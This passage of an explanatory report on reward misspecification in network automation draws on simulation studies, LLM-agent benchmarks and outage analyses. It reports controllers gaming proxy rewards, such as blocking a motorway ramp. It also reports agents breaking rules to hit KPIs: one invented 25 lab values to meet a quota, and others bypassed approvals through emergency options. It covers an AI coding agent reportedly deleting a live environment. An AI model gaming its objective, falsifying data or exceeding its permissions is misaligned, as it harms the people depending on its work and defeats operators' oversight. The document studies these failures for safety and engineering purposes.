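The remedy is to subtract a penalty during training for straying from the base policy. One simulation of cars merging onto a motorway used average speed as a proxy for the true objective, total commute time. The base policy, which imitated human drivers, scored −2.28 on the true objective (in thousands; closer to zero is better), while a controller trained on average speed alone scored −57.38. With the best version of the penalty, the controller scored −1.15, better than the base policy and not far from the −0.93 of a controller trained on commute time. The penalty's effect depends on what it measures. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalising unusual doses failed to improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising unusual combinations of glucose level and dose worked. Small changes could add up in the same way if a network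 controller turned power down a little every night.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, too narrow a scope

The motorway simulation comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which sorts flawed rewards into three kinds. Each has an equivalent in a network.

| Error | Road traffic | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The penalty for changing lanes is too small. | The penalty for changing routes is too small, so the controller keeps moving traffic for tiny gains and packets arrive out of order. |
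| Wrong concept | Average speed stands in for commute time. | The number of open alarms stands in for the number of faults, and it also falls when software clears alarms without repairing anything. |
| Too narrow a scope | A city measures speed on highways only, and congestion moves to local streets. | An operator measures congestion on its backbone only, and congestion moves to the links nearest the customers. |

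The ten blocked flows are a problem of scope. Latency is reasonable to measure, but the mean includes only the flows that are not blocked. Classifying errors is useful because each type needs a different correction. Reweighting can't reliably make up for something the score leaves out, as in the cell-sleep example, though operators may be tempted to try it first because the weights are the easiest to change.

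Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained controllers on each flawed reward, then measured how much of the true reward the controllers earned. To see what happens as controllers become more capable, they varied the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied the length of training, how finely the controller could adjust its actions and how accurately it could observe its surroundings.

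In the motorway case, the controller drove a few of the cars, and the rest behaved as if people were driving them. Small models learned to merge, which slowed the traffic on the main road slightly. Larger models kept their car stopped on the ramp. The many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the people in the stopped car never finished their commute. This is the same method as blocking the slow flows, except that it arose during training without human help, and only when the model was large enough.

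Across the study, more capable controllers tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Five of the nine flawed rewards did damage, and in four of those the true reward collapsed at a certain model size, with little warning in the results for smaller models. The damage depended on the kind of error. Wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases, a wrong concept in three of four, and too narrow a scope in the only case tested. Nine hand-built examples are far too few to estimate reliable rates of harm, but they suggest checking the concept and scope before tuning weights.

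A flawed reward that does no harm in one test may still do harm in another. In Riverraid, a reward that under-penalised jerky movement did no damage when the model was made larger, but what appears to be the same reward led to worse results with longer training. These were small controllers from 2022, tested in simulators, and none of them ran a communication network. The pattern still matters to an operator who replaces a controller with a more capable one and keeps the same reward, because good results from the old controller are weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

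### Language models under pressure to hit a KPI

A reinforcement learning controller learns only from its reward. An LLM agent can usually read the rules as well, so engineers might hope that writing them down is enough to prevent unwanted solutions.

Combining the two technologies brings back the search for gaps in the rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used reinforcement learning to train an open language model to propose strategies under simulated regulations. The prompt contained the rules and the scoring but never asked for loopholes. For 32 of the 72 simulations, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. The trained model's strategies matched 61.25% of the missing amendments, compared with 53.75% for the untrained model when it was given the same number of attempts at once. The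 exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the model may have read about some of these loopholes beforehand and a second language model did the scoring.

Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the software added a rule against it, and the search then found subtler loopholes. The same could happen to an operator that adds a constraint after every incident while its controller continues training.

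Most LLM agents that operators use today get their goals from instructions. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Li, Fung and colleagues test what happens when such an agent can't reach its KPI honestly. They have since updated the benchmark with models from 2026. In each of its 40 scenarios, the agent works with files and commands on an isolated computer, and its instructions give it a role, a list of rules and a task tied to a KPI. Every scenario has two versions that differ only in wording. The mandated version requires the agent to reach the KPI target, while the incentivised version only makes clear that much depends on reaching it.

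In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite 50 a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory value just above the cut-off. One model labelled these values as data entry errors, replaced all 25 with invented ones and met its quota. A network agent that can edit thresholds or counters could meet its targets in the same way.

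A panel of four language models graded the runs for intentional violations. The rate across the 12 tested models ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models were at 25% or above. Models often committed violations under pressure without being ordered to, at rates of up to 56.4% in the incentivised version. When the researchers later showed the models their own runs and asked for a judgement, the models condemned between 61% and 96% of their violations, so ignorance explains only some of them. Newer versions weren't reliably better than their 2025 predecessors. The rate fell in five product families and rose in four, and the clearest changes were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT and from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok.

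These percentages aren't forecasts for a live deployment. Li and colleagues wrote the scenarios to tempt the agent, nearly half of them concern healthcare, and no human checked the grades. Even the model with a 0% rate could fail in as many as 8.8% of scenarios, because only 40 were tested. For a buyer, the most useful findings are probably the spread between models and the effect of the setting. Two scenarios asked for almost identical statistical checks, but the models cheated in 66.7% of runs when the checks were for a journal article and in 4.5% when they were for a grant renewal.

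*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of an operations centre. In its 97 office scenarios, the agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing software that still awaits change approval or stopping another team's running job. The person who assigned the task and everyone who could grant an exception have left. Sometimes the user's instruction contains the rule, and sometimes only an internal document does. The researchers ran each task with and without "persistence", meaning an instruction to see the job through and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early.

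| Where the rule stands | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% violations | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The figures are averages over 12 open models, whose violation rates ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% with persistence and the rule in a document. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In a sample that another language model reviewed, the agent had usually written the rule down too. The most common way around a blocked procedure was an emergency option meant for other circumstances. Persistence raised violations most, by 22.3 percentage points, in the scenarios about bypassing approvals and change windows. Half of the additional violations came before any reminder, so the opening instruction to finish the job caused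 many of them.

The setup is harsh because the agent can't ask anyone and can comply only by stopping, but night shifts can be like that too. Given the difference between the table's rows, an operator can put a rule in the instruction itself instead of relying on a procedure document that the agent reads during the task. Even then, violations occur in one run out of twelve under persistence.

These are borderline cases of an unintended optimum. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the rules are part of the agent's instructions, so a run that breaks them scores well on the KPI but doesn't meet everything the operator specified. The agent acted as if its objective were a weighted sum of the KPI and rule compliance, and broke a rule to improve the KPI although nobody had told it that it could.

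### Controllers that are each right on their own

Two well-specified controllers can also produce a result that neither operator team wanted. Suppose a north and a south controller each have 12 Gbps of traffic on their own 10 Gbps link, and both can use an empty third link of 10 Gbps. Each is configured to minimize the load on its busiest link. The north controller calculates that moving 6 Gbps to the third link would leave both of its links at 60%. The south controller does the same calculation at the same moment, and both move their traffic. The third link must now carry 12 Gbps, so it is as overloaded as the first two were, and the overload affects customers in both regions.

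Each controller then corrects for what it measures, and the load on the third link goes from 12 to 6 to 9 to 7.5 Gbps, approaching 8, the best value for everyone. The swings shrink here because both controllers have the same goal and react at the same pace, but they may not shrink if the controllers have opposed goals.

Conflicts like this are a growing concern in mobile networks because of Open RAN, an approach in which operators combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. Small applications steer the radio network: xApps act within 10 milliseconds to a second, and rApps on longer timescales. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry group that writes the specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict between them:

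- A direct conflict arises when two applications set the same parameter, for instance the share of radio capacity for one group of users.
- In an indirect conflict, the applications set different parameters that affect each other or the same KPI, and the connection is observable. One might hand phones over to a cell that another is about to switch off.
- An implicit conflict works the same way, except that nobody can observe the connection directly.

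*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) measured a direct conflict between two xApps on a network emulator with one base station and six phones. One xApp aimed for high throughput and delivered a median of about 4 Mbps when it ran alone. The other aimed to save energy and kept to about 5 of the 50 available blocks of radio capacity. When both ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput was about half what the first xApp delivered alone, and the network used more capacity than it did under the second alone, so neither goal was met. In a later part of the study, throughput fell by about 32% with what seems to be the same pair, so the size of the loss is less certain than the fact that throughput fell.

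Each application drew a new allocation every quarter of a second, at random around a fixed average, and neither was a trained optimiser. The experiment therefore clearly shows two policies competing over one parameter, but it doesn't test intelligent controllers. Brach del Prever and colleagues also profiled three xApps trained by reinforcement learning and found mostly small conflicts, but those three shared the same goals. The experiment doesn't cover the case that should worry an operator most, in which two capable controllers from different suppliers have opposed goals.

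PACIFISTA is a tool for finding such conflicts before deployment. It runs each application in a sandbox, records which values it sets and how the KPIs change, and scores how much the results of two applications differ, from 0 to 1. The operator chooses a tolerance, and the software admits applications in order of priority as long as no score exceeds it. At a tolerance of 0.25, the tool kept out the application that reduced throughput by 32% but admitted one that reduced it by 16%, so someone still has to decide whether a 16% loss is acceptable.

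For conflicts that remain, *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) matches types of conflict with ways to arbitrate. The paper is a working draft from industry and university researchers.

| Conflict | Example | Ways to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | One intent caps a cell's throughput below 5 Mbps and another demands more than 8. | Refuse a request or apply a priority |
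| Trade-off between goals | More bandwidth costs more money. | Compare utilities or negotiate |
| Competition for a resource | Two agents need the same link. | Prices, fixed shares or priority queues |
| Order of actions | The result depends on which agent changes a device first. | Make the agents take turns |
| Side effects | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage and a power-saving feature undoes the gain. | Rehearse both actions on a digital twin (a model of the network) or check the effects afterwards |
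| Clash with a rule outside the intents | An agent's plan meets a setting that an engineer made by hand. | Turn the rule into an intent or give it precedence |

Fixed shares would solve the example with three links. If each controller gets 5 Gbps of the third link, its best choice on its own is to move 4 Gbps there, which puts all three links at 80%, the best possible result. However, fixed shares do not adjust when traffic changes. If traffic changes to 14 Gbps in the north and 10 Gbps in the south, the same shares leave the northern links at 93%, although 80% everywhere is still possible.

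Comparing utilities avoids that waste but usually means adding them up, which produces another weighted sum with all the same weaknesses. Janz and colleagues warn that choosing the formula implicitly settles operational questions. They also list voting, formal argument, joint optimisation over shared constraints, and controllers that learn to cooperate, but they consider the guarantees of learned cooperation too weak for it to be the main safeguard where an operator has firm service commitments.

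According to the draft, whether a conflict shows up on inspection matters more than its type. Software can find the conflict between the two throughput limits by comparing the intents. The antenna and the power-saving feature clash only in the running network, so a checker that reads intents will miss the problem. The draft therefore recommends three layers: rules that exclude some actions from the start, a method of arbitration for the rest, and a rehearsal on a digital twin. If all of these fail, the system returns to the last working configuration and calls an operator. This seems sensible, but the draft is a survey of methods and reports no test of the combination. It also observes that conflicts come from agents that act, so an agent that only reports can clash with others only through the agents it informs. An easy way for operators to limit conflicts in the meantime is to let fewer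 agents make changes.

### Are these ordinary engineering mistakes?

A sceptical engineer could argue that these failures are ordinary mistakes and not specific to optimisation. In one case, somebody forgot to count the blocked flows, which a colleague should have noticed and which takes one line to correct. In the other, somebody let two controllers share a link without giving either any information about the other.

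Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Expectation Alignment* (2024) partly supports this view. They argue that a designer picks a reward that would produce the wanted behaviour if the system worked as the designer imagines. In their example, one of two switches leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed them up. The reward would be exactly right if the switches worked as the supervisor believes. Likewise, an engineer who wrongly believes that blocked flows appear in the statistics as timeouts has written an objective that would be good if they did. The mistake is a false belief about equipment, which is an ordinary engineering mistake. The sceptic can also point out that four of Pan and colleagues' nine flawed rewards did no harm as the models grew, and that Skalse and colleagues (2022) thought reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

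But the mistake alone does not explain these results, because two of the experiments kept it the same and changed only the optimisation. On the motorway, the reward was equally wrong for every model, yet small models merged while large ones blocked the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same kind of flawed reward and got a result 25 times as bad as human driving or twice as good, depending on whether the training penalised unusual behaviour.

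Careful review has limits too. In the example with the switches, no reward that the supervisor would approve leads to the safe state. A reviewer with the same false belief would therefore reject the correct reward and approve the dangerous one. The explanation also fits the LLM agents least well, since they had been given the rule. Giving such an agent access to the emergency option can still be called a mistake, but it is a mistake in the permissions, not in the objective.

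Automated optimisation makes a flaw in a target more likely to matter, although the flaw must already exist and most flaws are easy to correct once somebody has seen them. Engineers who work by hand to lower mean latency have the same faulty target as the controller, but they would hardly think of disconnecting customers to reach it, because they know what the network is for. A KPI may therefore have served an operator well for twenty years only because the people using it never took it literally.

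## Judging an incident: unintended optimum, software fault or excess permission

Operators often discover a flawed objective only when they investigate an outage. They need to identify the type of failure because each type requires a different repair.

### Six questions for an incident report

1. What had the engineers told the system to achieve? The answer should be the reward, rule or instruction as it stood at the time, not the purpose that a spokesperson describes afterwards.
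2. What could the system see? This covers which measurements it had and how old they were.
3. What did the system itself do, as opposed to what happened in other systems as a result?
4. Did that action meet the goal as written?
5. Who or what could have stopped it? A person counts only if they had time to act and a way to reach the controls, which Facebook's engineers lacked at first in the company's 2021 outage.
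6. What is missing from the report?

The goal, the measurements and the action explain why a controller did something, while the safeguards explain only why nothing prevented it. This distinction matters most for excess permission, which means that a controller was able to do something its task didn't require. Excess permission can accompany any other kind of failure, so a company may be right to blame permissions and still not have explained why the controller acted as it did.

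| Finding | Kind of failure | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The action met the goal as written, and the engineers would have refused it. | Unintended optimum | The objective |
| The action missed the goal because the program didn't work as its designers meant it to. | Software fault | The code |
| The action missed the goal because the controller misread the situation. | Wrong diagnosis | The measurements or their interpretation |
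| The controller could do more than its task required. | Excess permission, alone or with any of the others | Access and approval |

Imagining a bug-free program with the same instructions and measurements helps separate an unintended optimum from a software fault. If that program would have done the same thing, correcting the code won't help. It is harder to establish whether the engineers would have approved the action beforehand, since incident reports rarely address this. The list of repairs is often the best clue, because a company that forbids an action after an outage probably never wanted it.

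### GitHub, October 2018: failover that worked as configured

GitHub, which hosts software projects, keeps much of its data in groups of database servers. In each group one server, the primary, accepts all writes (new or changed data), and the others hold copies. If a primary becomes unavailable, a program called Orchestrator picks a replacement. Instances of Orchestrator run in several places, and a majority must agree before it acts.

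At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance on failing optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's US East Coast network hub and its main data centre, also on the East Coast. The Orchestrator instances on the West Coast and in a public cloud formed a majority and began promoting West Coast servers to primaries. When the connection returned after 43 seconds, GitHub's applications started sending writes across the country. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), service remained degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

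The new arrangement was so harmful because the East Coast applications couldn't work with the delay of a cross-country round trip for most of their database calls, and because neither coast had a complete set of data. The East Coast servers held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups, while the West Coast servers were accepting new ones. Switching back would have lost data, so GitHub chose to protect it and accept a longer outage. Engineers rebuilt several terabytes of databases from backups, and the East Coast had all its primaries back at 11:12 UTC the next day. Working through the backlog, which included more than five million notifications to other companies' software, took until 23:03.

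GitHub doesn't show Orchestrator's configuration, but the description implies a goal like "every group has a primary that accepts writes". The failover met that goal. A program without bugs would have done the same, and GitHub says that Orchestrator's actions "behaved as configured". The configuration didn't account for how much delay the applications could tolerate. The first technical fix on GitHub's list was to stop Orchestrator from promoting primaries in another region, which suggests that the engineers would have rejected the move if they had seen it beforehand.

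That makes this the clearest unintended optimum of the four cases, with two reservations. Orchestrator follows rules and doesn't maximise a score, so "optimum" fits only loosely. The refusal also depends on how long the break lasts. If a fire had destroyed the East Coast data centre, a slow service from the West Coast might have been better than none, and no software could have told within 43 seconds whether the break would last.

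The first alerts came at 22:54, when the connection was already back, so no person could have stopped the failover. Only a limit in the configuration could have stopped it. GitHub doesn't explain who had allowed promotion across the country, or why, but it concedes that passing on the history of such trade-offs to newer engineers gets harder as a company grows.

### AWS, October 2025: a deleted plan

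The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, on 19 and 20 October 2025 was far larger. Bloomberg reported in *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025) that it disrupted hundreds of companies, including Apple and McDonald's. It lasted from 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 PM the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

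The trouble started in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services rely. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. Because the right addresses change constantly, AWS lets software update them. A program called the Planner writes plans that assign traffic to equipment, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into force. The failure then took four steps:

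1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, began applying it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied the newest one everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The fast Enactor ran its clean-up routine, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The routine deleted the old plan that was now in force.

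DynamoDB's domain name then resolved to no address, and the deletion left the records in a state that no Enactor could update. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM.

The deletion was a software fault. The clean-up routine obeyed its own rule, so the deletion could look like an unintended optimum to someone who considered only that rule. But the routine belongs to a system meant to keep DynamoDB reachable, and an empty record is the worst possible result for that purpose. A check meant to stop old plans from replacing new ones failed because of timing. Without that bug, the newer plan would have stayed in force. AWS also treats the deletion as a software fault, and it switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing error and add protections against incorrect plans. The GitHub incident, by contrast, did not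 involve a bug.

Restoring DNS did not end the outage. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the program that manages AWS's physical servers had gradually lost its registrations with them. It then tried to renew so many at once that they expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to slow incoming work and restart parts of the system by hand.

Later that morning, a third automated system took working equipment out of service. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, regularly test whether each server is healthy. Some new servers went into use before their network settings had arrived, so they failed the test although they were working. The results flipped between pass and fail, the extra load slowed the testing system, and automatic failover removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers disabled that failover at 9:36 AM,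 and the connection errors stopped.

This part of the outage resulted from a wrong diagnosis. A failed test is normally good evidence of a broken server, and an engineer with no other information might have removed the same equipment. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove, which would reduce the damage from a wrong diagnosis. Since a single outage can contain several kinds of failure, the six questions work best when asked about each automated action separately.

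### The routing leak of June 2019

The internet's tens of thousands of networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver to. If two routes cover the same address, routers use the one for the smaller block of addresses. BGP optimisers use this rule to steer traffic.

The Internet Society's *BGP super-blunder* explains that DQE Communications, an internet provider in Pennsylvania, used an optimiser from Noction to improve its connectivity. The optimiser split blocks of internet addresses into smaller ones. One block of 4,096 addresses, which belonged to Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites for others, became two blocks of 2,048. Routers inside DQE's network preferred the smaller blocks, so DQE could move that traffic to a better path without altering the original route.

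On 24 June 2019, DQE passed the artificial routes to a customer, Allegheny Technologies, which passed them to Verizon, which announced them to the rest of the internet. Routers around the world then sent traffic for Cloudflare, Amazon and many others through two small networks that could not carry it. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* reports that the company lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point. Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, uses archived routing data to date the leak of Cloudflare's routes to between 10:34:25 and 12:38:54 UTC. He found at least 101 leaked Cloudflare routes and cites an outside count of about 2,400 affected networks.

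The companies disagree about who is to blame. Cloudflare mostly blames Verizon, which could have capped the number of routes it accepted from a customer or checked them against public registries. Three other large carriers, AT&T, NTT and Telia, kept the leak out by rejecting any route from one top-level carrier that passes through another such carrier further along, because legitimate routes never do. Noction confirms that its product generated the routes but says the major cause was inadequate filtering at all three networks. It adds that splitting blocks is an optional feature and that its staff test at installation whether the new routes stay inside the customer's network.

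The leak scored badly on the optimiser's own objective, so it doesn't count as an unintended optimum. The optimiser served one network and the rest of the internet suffered, but the details don't quite support blaming an objective with too narrow a scope. DQE chose an optimiser that splits blocks, so its engineers had no reason to refuse the splitting itself. They would certainly have refused to announce the results to the world, but that announcement didn't serve the optimiser's goal either, because it flooded DQE's own network.

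Excess permission fits better. Cisco (2019) quotes a technical definition of a route leak as the spread of routing announcements "beyond their intended scope", and three companies in a row could have enforced that scope but did not. The optimiser could also have limited the spread with NO_EXPORT, a standard BGP tag for routes that the receiving network should not pass on. Noction later announced an option to add the tag automatically, but left it off by default because some customers run several networks and need to exchange routes between them. In *Shining a light on ambulance chasers*, posted to a mailing list for network operators, Kumari (2020) compared this default to "shipping hand grenades with the pins removed". Noction replies that the tag often gets lost between routers, so networks need filters anyway. Both the tag and the filters limit where routes can spread without changing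 which routes the optimiser prefers.

The public record is incomplete. BTW Media points out that Noction did not publish DQE's configuration, a record of changes or any test results. The trigger is also uncertain. On the day of the leak, Snijders (2019) suspected in *CloudFlare issues?* that Allegheny had connected a new line to Verizon without setting rules for which routes to pass on. BTW Media cites an analysis by the firm Qrator Labs that links the start of the leak to one of Allegheny's routing sessions coming back up. Verizon had not answered Cloudflare more than eight hours after the leak began.

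Even so, the case is well documented for its kind, because the vendor admitted that its product was involved. Less than three weeks earlier, on 6 June, the Swiss data-centre company Safe Host had leaked over 70,000 routes to China Telecom, according to APNIC's *Large European routing leak sends traffic through China Telecom* (2019). Many of the routes were unusually specific, which Internet Society's *Large European Routing Leak Sends Traffic Through China Telecom*, a republished version of the article, treats as a sign of an optimiser "or similar technology". That is a reasonable guess, but the article offers no other evidence for it.

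### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025: the Kiro dispute

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon sells to customers and uses in its own operations. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage at AWS two months earlier. Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February.

The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of its report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, and the agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption to a customer-facing system lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally apply. A senior AWS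 employee described this outage and another involving Amazon Q Developer, also an AWS AI tool, as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon attributes the event to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon considers AI's involvement a coincidence and says any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson cited in GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* said the other event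 took place elsewhere in the company.

The six questions show how little the two accounts contradict each other about December, and how much both leave open.

| Question | Financial Times' sources | Amazon's public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To "resolve an issue", with no further detail | Not stated |
| What the agent could see | Not stated | Not stated |
| Action | Deleting and recreating the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
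| Result | 13 hours of interruption | A "brief" interruption of one service in one region |
| Safeguards | The engineer's permissions, no second approval | A role with too many permissions |

Excess permission is the safest verdict, because both sides describe it. Outside engineers also found it the most surprising part. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, said in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". Investigating a fault seldom requires so much access. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a developer on Kiro's team describes an agent that diagnoses faults in live systems and only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls.

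Amazon is therefore right that any tool with such access can do damage. But this answers only why nothing stopped the agent. It does not explain why an agent that could have tried many other remedies would delete a live system, assuming that it did. Three explanations fit the reported facts:

- The instructions asked Kiro to clear a fault and did not require the service to stay available. Rebuilding everything would clear the fault, so the action would score well, and it would be an unintended optimum.
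- The instructions did require the service to stay available. Deleting it then missed the goal, and the agent either misread the situation or planned badly.
- The engineers would have accepted a rebuild that took a few minutes, but a fault in the process stretched it to 13 hours. The agent's choice would then be defensible.

The instructions and the record of approvals would settle much of this. If Kiro asks for authorisation by default, either somebody had changed that setting or somebody approved the plan. An engineer who read and approved the plan can hardly count as someone who would have refused it. The newspaper's source says the engineers let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the setting had been changed, but Amazon has not said which happened.

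AWS wrote an internal report that may contain the answers but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Stack notes that Amazon, in describing the repair, did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the new review covers access by agents. The available evidence neither proves nor rules out that an AI agent gamed its objective.

### From single cases to general claims

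None of these cases shows how often automated changes go wrong. Two outages involving AI tools could represent a high or low failure rate, depending on the number of changes, which is unknown. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has provided no data for an independent check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Amazon could still be right that the tools' involvement was a coincidence. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports a company target for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week. At that level of use, AI tools would have been used in the work preceding many outages even if they caused none of them.

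Noction came closer to giving a base rate. It counted almost 2,300 routing leaks or hijacks in seven months and said its optimiser had played a part in one. That is a share of all incidents, not a rate per optimiser, so a dangerous product could have a tiny share if few networks used it. The count also does not show how many of the other leaks involved competing products.

Published reports also cover only some incidents. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has "broad and significant customer impact". Its list contains 18 events from April 2011 to October 2025. The list includes the DNS failure but not the Kiro outage, the case most relevant to AI agents. Outsiders might never have heard of that outage without the leak to a newspaper.

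Companies also choose how to describe their own failures. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, one of which lasted six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. The newspaper reported that somebody removed the phrase before the meeting where the document was to be used. The deletion doesn't prove that the phrase was true, since a first draft can be mistaken. Amazon replied that the newspaper had already corrected some of its claims, that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless describes the cause as unrelated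 to AI, because its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. As with Kiro, the company blames the missing safeguard and treats the bad advice as incidental. A reader who asks separately what caused the error and what let it spread can accept Amazon's facts without accepting that conclusion.

Only one case in this record involved a learned controller, and it is the least documented. Orchestrator, AWS's DNS programs and Noction's optimiser are all conventional software. GitHub's outage is good evidence that an incomplete goal can lead to an unwanted solution without machine learning. It doesn't show how much more often a controller trained by reinforcement learning, or an LLM agent, would find one. Operators still depend mainly on experiments like the motorway simulation to estimate that.

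The most serious gap is that an unintended optimum may never be reported. People write incident reports when an alarm goes off or customers complain, and an unintended optimum may cause neither. In the valley that lost its only cell at night, no alarm would have sounded, and the residents had no signal to call and complain.

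## Testing for unintended optima before release

An unintended optimum that triggers no alarm is easiest to catch before release. A team normally starts by testing a newly trained controller offline, searching for conditions in which it fails and trying to prove that it can't make certain bad decisions. The team then has the controller monitor the live network before allowing it to make changes. For an LLM agent that repairs faults, benchmarks replace the proofs. All of these tests need a measure of success, and an unintended optimum will pass if that measure doesn't account for the damage.

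### Searching for the worst case

A good average on recorded traffic tells a team little about rare conditions. The obvious remedy is to look for the conditions that give the controller its lowest score, but such a search mostly turns up dead links on which any controller would do badly. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, look instead for the largest regret:

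R(e) = J(πₑ*; e) − J(π; e)

Here e is a scenario (a sequence of network conditions over time), π is the controller under test, πₑ* is the best available alternative in that scenario, and J is the total reward. Regret is large only where another controller would have coped. The search, called ReGuard, runs in a loop:

1. Engineers set limits on what counts as realistic, such as a maximum rate of packet loss.
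2. A separate reinforcement learning program proposes a scenario.
3. The controller and a few established algorithms go through the scenario in isolated copies of the network.
4. The program earns a reward equal to the regret, so it learns to propose scenarios with larger gaps.

Hè and colleagues tested three learned controllers: Pensieve, which picks the quality of streamed video; Sage, which decides how fast a computer sends data (congestion control); and Park, which spreads jobs over servers. In the scenarios that the search found, the three performed 43% to 64% worse than the alternatives. On ordinary traffic, the gap was 1.7% for Sage and 0.3% for Park. In one bad case, a fast link occasionally lost packets, and Sage slowed down so sharply after each loss that its throughput was 94% below that of BBR, a widely used hand-written algorithm.

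When many tiny jobs arrived after a burst of large ones, Park sent 97.3% of the tiny jobs to slow servers while fast servers stood idle. The best alternative sent 81.1% of the tiny jobs to the idle fast servers.

These are real weaknesses, but they aren't unintended optima, because the controller scored badly on its own reward in each case. The search looks for high regret in that reward, so it misses scenarios where the controller scores well by doing something operators don't want. In the earlier example with ten slow flows, blocking them gives a mean latency 1.39 ms lower than repairing the path. The controller that blocks them therefore has a regret of −1.39 ms, and the search would discard the scenario as a success.

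A team can fix this by scoring the same runs with a different measure. If every blocked flow counts as a one-second timeout, the regret becomes 8.41 ms, and the search would favour the scenario. Hè and colleagues didn't try a different measure. Their reward for Sage combines delivery rate, delay and packet loss, and they leave fairness between flows to future work. A controller that starved every other flow on a shared link could therefore score very well in their test.

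The regret found is provably a lower bound on the worst possible regret, and it falls short of the worst by at most ε + δ. Here ε is how far the search fell short of the best scenario, and δ is how far the alternatives fall short of the true optimum. A team will rarely know either number. Finding a large regret therefore proves that the controller has a weakness, but finding a small one doesn't rule that out.

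ReGuard also turns its findings into runtime protection. It compares the controller's actions in the bad scenarios with those of the successful alternative, labels each risky situation "back off", "push harder" or "leave alone", and compiles the labels into simple threshold rules. One rule for Park applies when the incoming job is small, a slow server has a backlog and a fast server would remain lightly loaded. Further rules then direct the job to the fast servers.

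The rules removed 79% to 85% of the gap in the first round. Hè and colleagues then ran the search again on the protected controllers, which is a harder test than replaying the old scenarios because it looks for new ones that the rules missed. After three rounds, Sage's gap had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8% and Park's from 33.5% to 2.4%, although the paper elsewhere gives Park's starting gap as 43.5%. Retraining on the bad scenarios worked less well because it made the controllers worse on ordinary traffic. All the tests ran in simulators and emulators, so it is not yet known how well the rules would work on a live network.

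### Are learned controllers easier to break?

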